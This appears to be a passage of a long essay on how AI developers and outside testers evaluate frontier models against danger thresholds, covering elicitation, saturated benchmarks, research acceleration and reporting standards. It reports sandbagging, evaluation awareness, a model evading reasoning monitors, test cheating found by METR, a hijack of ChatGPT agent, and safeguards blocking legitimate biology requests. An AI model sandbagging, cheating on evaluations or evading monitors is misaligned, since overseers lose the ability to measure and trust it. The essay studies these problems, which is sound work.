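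Anthropic, by contrast, shifted emphasis from yes-or-no thresholds toward overall assessments of risk in version 3.0 of its policy, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single score leaves out. But it gives outsiders less to check, and a company under pressure to release a model has more room to explain away a worrying result. Anthropic could keep the broader assessment and still publish a score above which it would have to justify deciding that a model lacks the capability.

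The company relies heavily on tests that people run. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the company's decision on that model depended mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice in such tests. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Automated tests are cheap to repeat on every checkpoint, but they probably can't measure the kind of judgement that CB-2 concerns. Exercises with experts can measure it, but they are slow, expensive and hard for an outsider to rerun.

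Anthropic's two thresholds are also far apart. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures against both kinds of risk for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though it judged that the models met only CB-1. The post proposes intermediate levels based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. One such level might be ten working days saved. The rise from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 to 15 for Mythos 5.2 would then have triggered a consequence that Anthropic had set in advance.

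### Decisions by comparison with an earlier model

Developers can skip much of this work if a new model is clearly weaker than one they have already assessed. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. The argument is sound if Mythos 5 really was below the threshold and the tests cover the abilities that matter.

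The argument is harder to make if the models are about equal. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, so it also had to argue that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. A set of short tests can't settle that claim because it is about a researcher's whole job.

A long series of comparisons can also carry an old mistake forward. Anthropic presents its argument about the risk of misaligned behaviour as a list of changes since the last model. For Mythos 5.2, it acknowledged that greater abilities had weakened some of its supporting claims, but said the conclusions still held because it had more than enough evidence. Mowshowitz mostly accepts this for now, but worries that a developer could dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer applies to the model.

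### OpenAI's split decision on GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together but found that only Astra reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version of its safety framework defines High as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one heading for tests "used to assess High" self-improvement capabilities and another for "additional informational assessments". This division helps readers see which results OpenAI counted towards the decision. But the determination, as Mowshowitz quotes it, doesn't name a test or score that Astra passed and Sol failed, so readers can't tell from it which tests decided the outcome.

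Astra and Sol probably differ little in general coding ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about one fifth of the cost. The models may differ more on long research projects, in which a model has to choose what to try and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run and serve models. Two models with similar coding scores could therefore differ substantially as research assistants. But these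 figures describe the agents that staff were using before the November release, so they can't explain why OpenAI put Astra above the threshold and Sol below it.

Sol's low price complicates the decision further. Suppose Astra solves a research task 60% of the time and Sol solves it 30% of the time. For the price of one attempt by Astra, OpenAI could run five by Sol, and if the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. The extra attempts help only if answers are easy to check, as they often are when the task is to make code run faster. For such tasks, a cheap model below the threshold could speed up research more than an expensive model above it.

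The finding about Astra is also easier to defend than the finding about Sol. Success in a fair test shows that a model can do the work, and poor elicitation could only have hidden further ability. But to conclude that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to assume that the elicitation was good enough. Anthropic's CB-2 decision depends on the same assumption.

As recently as July, none of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at that level, but an internal model may have reached it earlier.

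OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These bodies can catch mistakes by the team that ran the tests, but they belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

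### What distorts the results

Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% with a custom setup, which let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard test is fairer for comparing companies, but a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability should care more about the 99.9%, because an attacker can use whichever setup works best.

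Developers sometimes notice that a test may understate a model's abilities but can't fix it in time. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for harmful actions that it could take only once. Anthropic was less confident in the result because it considered the model "under-elicited". Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* notes that the company had no alternative test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted scores against reasoning effort instead of giving a single number. This helps because a curve that is still rising at the highest effort suggests that the model could do better with more computing time.

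Testing a different checkpoint from the released one can overstate or understate the released model's capabilities. METR thought it unlikely that the early version of Mythos 5.2 it tested could fully automate Anthropic's research. That conclusion should apply at least as well to the released model, which was weaker at such work. If the early version had been the weaker one, the conclusion might not have applied to the released model. Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have given a figure for the difference between the two versions.

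Comparisons with older models have a similar problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card compares the model with recent snapshots of earlier models, whose scores can differ slightly from those OpenAI published at their launch. Part of an apparent improvement could therefore come from a change in the older model.

Short testing periods leave less time to find unexpected abilities. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4, while OpenAI had given some testers of newer models less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is one person's account of one model, but it suggests that a week may be too short to find some dangerous capabilities.

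Saturation is a problem because a perfect score shows only that the test was too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security holes into working attacks. In its post on the model, OpenAI says it was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious holes in Google's V8 browser engine that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

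The 61-point gap may reflect harder new problems as well as contamination. The test is also imprecise because it has only 20 problems, each worth five points. The low score doesn't show that the model was safe, because Astra found and exploited two previously unreported vulnerabilities during the test. OpenAI still put the model at its Critical level for cybersecurity, based on other evidence that included expert work on a hardened browser and operating system.

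A benchmark can be hard to interpret even when a model scores well below 100%. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 problems (39%) in ExploitGym, another test of attacks. Mowshowitz points out that some of the problems can't be solved, so the model solved more than 39% of the solvable ones.

When a model saturates automated tests, developers may ask their staff to judge its capabilities. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. If these 16 were a random sample, the result would still be consistent with up to about 17% of similar staff believing that it could.

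The employees also estimated how much the model increased their productivity, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%. Some of this range probably reflects different kinds of work, but they may also have interpreted the question differently. They were judging their own employer's product and knew that a positive answer could lead to stricter safeguards. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6, but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for its next major model.

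In a survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, though nobody had to make the trade. A record of which tasks the agents completed would make the answers better evidence.

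Evaluation awareness is a different problem because better elicitation may not solve it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI excluded the simulated coding tasks in which a model mentioned being tested, its estimate of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol changed by only four percentage points. This is the best available measure of how evaluation awareness affects results, but it covers only misbehaviour in coding.

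No comparable figure exists for tests of dangerous abilities. The GPT-6.2 models scored slightly lower than earlier ones on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging may be the reason. Chance or a side effect of training could also explain a small drop. OpenAI already treats both models as High in biology, so the lower scores did not change that classification.

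Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some from the final version and others from partly trained snapshots. Finding no cases in that sample would rule out a rate above about 0.3%, but only if the grader caught every case and every snapshot behaved alike. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever saying so in its written reasoning. This assumption becomes riskier as models get better at keeping things out of that reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

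### What outside testers add

Outside testers can try methods that the developer didn't think of, and they have less reason to hope for a particular answer. Their usefulness depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, METR had access to the model and its raw written reasoning, which ordinary users can't see, so METR could look for cheating as well as count correct answers.

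METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half of the time. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated before, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
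|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its answers are the same. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI concluded the same, but METR also showed that publishing a single time horizon would have been misleading.

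UK AISI contradicted a developer's result more directly when it recorded attacks by GPT-6 Astra on outside projects, after OpenAI's own test had found none. Both results can be correct, because the institute used different scenarios and instructions, but OpenAI's result alone would have given readers too favourable an impression of the model. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6's alignment, its safeguards and how well people could monitor it, and Apollo Research tested that model for sandbagging.

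The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has tested whole products as well as models. In 2025 it received early access to ChatGPT agent and then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and combined them with a way to hijack the agent. The attack got past OpenAI's protections about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because CAISI found them after release, the case also shows why testers with early access need enough time to use it.

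A government can affect a release without disputing any test result. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners. This changed only who could use the models at first, and OpenAI still classified them as High in cybersecurity and biology.

Outside testers can still depend on the developer for evidence, as METR did with Mythos 5.2. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it relied partly on Anthropic's own reports about the model's research ability. In one of these, the model solved a clear majority of an internal benchmark representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz thinks METR didn't get to run many tests and describes its evidence as close to anecdotal. Still, METR estimated that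 AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, very close to the threshold of 2, which gave readers a reason to question the company's determination on AI research.

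## What "we cannot rule out" means

When a developer writes that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it means that its evidence doesn't show that the model lacks it. Readers can't infer from this how likely the ability is, because the statement could be true whether the probability is 2% or 80%. To interpret it, they need to know what the developer is unsure about, how good its tests were, and what it will do in response.

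### Three kinds of uncertainty

Before training a model, a developer doesn't know exactly which abilities the training will produce, as OpenAI has admitted about its coming models. Testing today's models reduces this uncertainty only indirectly, by adding data points to a trend. Testing checkpoints during training helps more, because an ability may appear in a weak form before the model is finished.

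Once the model exists, the developer may doubt whether its tests measured what the model can do. Running more attempts can reduce the statistical uncertainty. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. With 10,000 attempts at the same success rate, it would be less than one point. But more attempts don't correct a flaw that affects all of them, such as the testers not giving the model a tool it needs.

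A model that suspects it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 often did, causes a similar problem, because it may behave differently in all the tests than it would in ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testers, and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. This evidence is useful if it doesn't share the tests' weaknesses.

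Even if a developer measures a score perfectly, the test may not reflect the real danger. More teams in Anthropic's CB-2 exercise would have made the feasibility score more precise, but nobody knows which score on a harmless project corresponds to success with a weapon. To find out, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a test closer to the real task.

Such a test is much easier to build in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, and if it finds and exploits a new security hole, it has demonstrated the dangerous ability itself. Developers can therefore resolve a doubt about cybersecurity within weeks, but they may remain unsure about biology for several generations of models.

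### How much a clean result is worth

A clean test result lowers the probability that a model is above a threshold. The size of the drop depends mainly on the tests' sensitivity, which is the share of models above the threshold that they would detect.

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its new model has a 20% chance of being above a threshold. Suppose also that its tests have a 10% false-alarm rate, meaning they wrongly flag one in ten models below the threshold. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be above the threshold and 800 below, and the tests would correctly clear 720 of the 800. They would also clear some of the 200 by mistake.

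| Sensitivity of the tests | Models above the threshold that the tests miss | Models below it that the tests clear | Chance that a cleared model is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| 95% | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the starting probability, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then:

P(above, given a clean result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

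A clean result on the weaker tests only halves the developer's original estimate, to 10%, while a clean result on the stronger tests cuts it to about a fourteenth. The false-alarm rate matters much less, since lowering it to zero would only change the 10% to 9%. Readers therefore can't learn much from a clean result unless the developer also reports how sensitive its tests are.

The starting probability matters too. If the developer's next model is more capable and the developer starts from 50%, a clean result lowers the probability to 31% with the weaker tests and 5% with the stronger ones. The same clean result on the same tests is less reassuring as models approach the threshold.

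A second round of testing helps only if it can catch what the first round missed. If two tests each have a sensitivity of 60% and their errors are independent, passing both reduces the original 20% probability to about 5%. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because they use the same inadequate tools, the probability stays at the 10% it reached after the first test.

Developers can't measure sensitivity directly because they don't have models known to be above the threshold. They could approximate it by training a model to hide a known harmless ability and counting how often testers bring it out. The result would still be uncertain, since a hidden harmless ability may be easier to find than a hidden dangerous one. But even a rough range would help readers tell whether they were closer to the first or second row of the table.

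### How developers have acted on doubt

Several determinations since 2025 combine similar expressions of doubt with quite different consequences.

| Model and date | The developer's position | Main evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might help novices build biological weapons | Safety tests and modelling | Release with stronger protections |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No "definitive evidence" of High biological capability | Not conclusive in either direction | Release with the safeguards for High |
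| GPT-6 Astra, August 7, 2026 | "Cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | Evaluations still in progress | Further evaluation before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 1, 2026 | Critical | Included expert work on a hardened browser and operating system | Formal classification, then release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty | Poor judgement and calibration in exercises with people | Release without a CB-2 classification |

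Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. These protections combine tighter security against theft with safeguards against weapons-related misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not rule this out, though it had done so for earlier models. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Kaplan told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a user "might" be able to make a dangerous virus.

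Anthropic also said it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. This is a much stronger claim, and its credibility depends on what Anthropic would have accepted as evidence that the model needed ASL-4. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, including tests for warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic told Obsolete that it had since revised that policy and that the current version defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. But Obsolete notes that the detailed warning-sign tests were still missing. Without them, outsiders could see in general terms what Anthropic had ruled out, but not which results would have led it to a different conclusion.

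OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent two months later. Both classifications were precautionary, meaning that the developer applied the safeguards for a level because it couldn't show that the model was below it. "We cannot rule it out" then has the same effect as "it has reached the level", at least until better evidence arrives.

In the Astra case, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a finding in 25 days. A finding was possible because the experts' work on real, well-defended software was directly relevant to the definition of Critical.

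Anthropic made the opposite decision on Mythos 5.1, keeping it below CB-2 while admitting some uncertainty. It described the model as its most capable, with better "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning", which should have raised the starting probability that it could help with a novel weapon. Anthropic had already introduced protections against both known and novel weapons for Mythos 5, so a different classification might have changed little in practice. However, Mythos has looser biology safeguards than Fable and is available to approved organisations, so Anthropic's vetting of those organisations matters more if the classification is wrong.

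Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon is weaker than any of these. Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching certain levels, which leaves open whether it is approaching them and how close it is. Even if Google became certain that Argon was approaching a level, it would not have determined that Argon had reached it. The statement is useful as an early warning, but a reader can't hold Google to it without knowing how close counts as "approaching" and what Google will do at that point.

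### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

The sharpest disagreement of autumn 2026 was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked with the company from August 12 to October 29 and had access to staff, computing data and scores for unreleased models. It published its conclusions on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true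 figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

A few days later, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it did not believe internal use of the model was doubling the company's pace of research. Mowshowitz objects to this statement and would treat the model as having reached the threshold.

The two statements concern different things, though. METR estimated the pace of the whole company, using data from several models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and Model 4 is newer. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes data from these new models.

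METR's figure of 1.9 also reflects causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The increase was 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so on this rough calculation AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is below 2.

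Counting only the acceleration caused by AI weakens the objection that 32 of the 100 refits behind Anthropic's 1.88 estimate reached 2, but doesn't remove it. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 before AI's contribution alone reached 2. The published interval for the 1.88 estimate ends at 2.28, so few of the refits would reach 2.25. But METR's interval extends to 2.8, and the 80% is a guess. Anthropic's belief was probably correct under this narrow reading, but its evidence could not rule out that the belief was wrong.

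The narrow reading may not be the right one, because a company can double its pace of research through several models without any single model doubling it. If four models in a row each speed up research by 20%, the pace roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The company might never cross a threshold that applied to each model's addition separately, however fast its research was moving.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the threshold more broadly. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, she said that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic's S-1 filing gives her reading some support, because it cites the company's overall rate of progress as well as its expectations for future models.

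People often confuse staff productivity with the pace of progress. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

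A calculation that METR (2026) published in July shows why even a huge increase in coding can have a modest effect. The average contributor at Anthropic was producing about eight times as much code as before. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's total gain in output is:

U = 8^β

U is the gain and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. For illustration, if coding took 40% of a researcher's time, the gain would be about 2.3. The full model also allows coding and other work to be harder or easier to substitute for each other. In this example, those two assumptions give gains of about 2.2 and 2.3, so the choice hardly matters. These gains describe researchers' output, but the company's progress also depends on computing power and how long experiments take to run.

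In April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this. It took the observed gain to be about fourfold, which would make the required gain about 40-fold, and reasoned that progress would much more than double if people really worked 40 times faster.

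The later evidence supports the critic. By October employees reported a 12-fold gain, only three times the April figure, and the company's pace had nearly doubled, which METR attributed mostly to AI. The comparison is rough, because the polls are unreliable and may have used different questions, but it suggests that Anthropic's April estimate made the threshold look further away than it was.

METR's estimate could also be too high or too low. AECI mostly measures tasks with checkable answers, on which models may be improving faster than on other work. Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But further automation could already be raising the pace above what past scores show.

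Outsiders can't do much to settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing exactly what drives the acceleration could help other companies accelerate too. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

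His reason is a good one for withholding research methods, but a less convincing one for accepting Anthropic's own summary instead. METR compared the company's public and private risk reports from August and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### Whether unpredictability makes testing pointless

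All this might suggest that testing before release isn't worth much. If nobody can predict which abilities a model will have, testers will check for the dangers they already know about and miss new ones. Testing may also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing the risk, since a model can cause harm while only its developer has access to it.

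These are good arguments against relying on a fixed set of tests just before release, but they don't make testing pointless. Developers need to run many tests because they can't predict a model's abilities accurately enough to prepare the right safeguards without them.

A test is more valuable when the developer is less sure of the answer beforehand. Suppose a test gives a worrying result for 60% of models above the threshold and 10% of models below it. If the developer's forecasts put the chance that its model is above the threshold at only 1%, a worrying result would raise that chance to about 6%, which might not change the decision. Starting from 20%, the same result would raise it to 60%.

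Unpredictability changes which tests are worth running. Developers should give skilled people time to explore a model without a fixed list of dangers, starting while the model is still in training. They should also keep looking after release, because some abilities will appear only when many people use the model for many purposes. A clean result from a standard set of tests provides very little evidence about dangers those tests don't cover.

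### Prudence or a way to avoid a number

A strong argument for precautionary classification is that a developer may not need to know precisely how likely a model is to be dangerous. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause harm 100 times as great as the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. The developer should then add them whether the chance is 2% or 80%, and could waste months trying to find out which it is.

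By this standard, even the better clean result in the earlier example would not be good enough, because it left a probability of 1.4%, which is above 1%. When one mistake would do so much more harm than the other, a developer should hesitate to remove safeguards because of a clean test.

Precaution can also prove unnecessary. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz recalls that OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, its 2019 language model, because it did not know what effect generating text on demand would have. The model proved harmless, though he thinks the concern was reasonable at the time. Anthropic's reason for not releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026 was much more specific. The model could find unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser.

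Precaution makes models less useful to legitimate users. Fable's safeguards block most biology research, though most people who study biology aren't trying to build weapons. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 is just as hard to misuse, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks were avoidable. A developer that never estimates the probability of harm will find it hard to decide how much blocking is justified.

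The critics' best argument is that a developer can keep taking precautions indefinitely instead of finding out whether the model has reached the level. Once it has applied the safeguards, it has less reason to pay for better tests. Nobody can later show that its judgement was wrong, because "We are treating it as High" is reasonable whether the model was just below the level or far above it. If the developer had instead estimated a 30% chance that the model had reached High, outsiders could compare that estimate with later evidence and with the outcomes of its other estimates.

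The probability also matters more when the response is more burdensome. Suppose the next level requires the developer to delay a release, at a loss of 30 units, and the harm is still 100 units. Delay is then worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 30%, so a 50% probability would justify it and a 10% probability would not. Precautionary classification is therefore prudent when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the possible harm. When the burden is large, a developer that gives no probability leaves out the most important part of its reasoning.

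### Who has to prove what

The developers of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent applied safeguards because they could not show that the models were below the threshold. For Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about CB-2 or had a wide margin of error on research acceleration, but still classified the models as below the threshold.

Outsiders had raised this problem with Anthropic's research threshold well before Mythos 5.2. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its automated tests for AI research were nearly saturated, and that employees who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily estimated a median twofold gain in productivity. Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments appear in a forum post by wunan, replied that the company had given very little evidence to rule out an imminent dramatic acceleration. He suspected that the employees' estimates were too high, and he didn't claim that such an acceleration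 was happening.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reached a similar view of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, because the employee survey was too small and its questions were too coarse and problematically framed. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. METR made the same criticisms in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

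Anthropic's claim that people, not AI, had made the advances behind Mythos Preview was also hard to check. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the company's admission that its interviews with those people were its most direct evidence but also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Outside reviewers received more detail, which is better than asking everyone to trust the company alone, but the public still had to take this evidence on trust.

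Anthropic has a serious reply to these critics. No developer can prove that a model lacks an ability, so if every doubt triggered the highest level, every capable model would reach it. The levels would no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and developers would have to apply their most expensive safeguards to every one. A developer should act on the balance of evidence, especially if it already has protections and can change its decision when better evidence arrives.

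Version 3 of Anthropic's policy takes roughly this approach. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes its basic principle as flexibility plus a "strong argument" that the risk is acceptable. He reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, though he sees some value in its regular risk reports and in the requirement that senior leaders and the board approve major advances in capability. But if the company decides what counts as a strong argument and can rewrite the policy, the system depends mainly on trust in the company.

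The critics' best reply is that higher thresholds involve worse harms, so a developer should require less proof of danger there rather than more. The earlier example supports them up to a point. If a delay means a loss of 30 units, it is justified only when the probability of harm is above 30% for a possible harm of 100 units, but above just 3% for a possible harm of 1,000. A more burdensome response therefore doesn't justify demanding stronger proof of danger if the possible harm has grown by a larger factor.

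The developer should have to show that the probability of danger is below a stated limit, because it has the model, the data and the money for better tests. Requiring it to prove that the probability is zero would block almost everything, while waiting for proof of danger would often mean waiting for the harm. If Anthropic had set the limit at 10% for a doubling of its overall pace, the 32 refits out of 100 would have put it over the limit, with no need to settle the central estimate.

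Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording already goes part of the way in that direction. Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it expects future models to meet the research threshold, so it would need a strong reason to classify its next, more capable model as below that threshold.

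## What system cards leave out

A developer that asks the public to accept its conclusion about a model has to publish enough about its tests for outsiders to check that conclusion. Several groups of researchers have reviewed system cards and found that they report many scores but often leave out details readers need to interpret them, such as a sample question, how much effort went into elicitation, or what result would have changed the conclusion.

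### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed reporting standard, specifies what a system card should include, but only for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, Stanford, the policy institute GovAI and SecureBio, which designs biology tests that developers use. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

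STREAM's first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance (3):** the danger the test concerns, the results that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading (9):** the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation (3):** the exact model version, the safeguards that were switched on, and the techniques testers used to get the best performance.
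- **Performance (3):** typical scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline (5):** how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison wasn't possible.
- **Interpretation (5):** the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

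Some of STREAM's criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A card partially satisfies a criterion if it has all the minimum elements STREAM lists, and fully satisfies it if it also has all or most of the further elements. A developer can withhold a dangerous detail and still get credit if an independent body has seen it and vouches for it.

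STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a test that is far too easy.

### Three cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM checklist to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have been following it.

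For most tests, two of the researchers scored the card independently, and then all three discussed the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew its criteria well but weren't neutral about whether it used the right criteria.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
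| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The three companies together did better than any one of them. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partially satisfied by at least one card, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one. A developer could therefore improve its card a good deal just by including the kinds of information its competitors already publish.

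The format of a test can change how models compare. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which each question has one correct option. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which a model has to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but readers of the card had no reason to suspect that the tie might be misleading.

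Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which makes the model look better than it should. Even so, Google's chart alone would have shown readers that the model had improved a little, but not that it was roughly level with experts on written tests.

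Anthropic's card reported on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, and those two abilities have very different implications for safety.

None of the cards satisfied seven of the criteria even partially. Reed and colleagues single out three of these:

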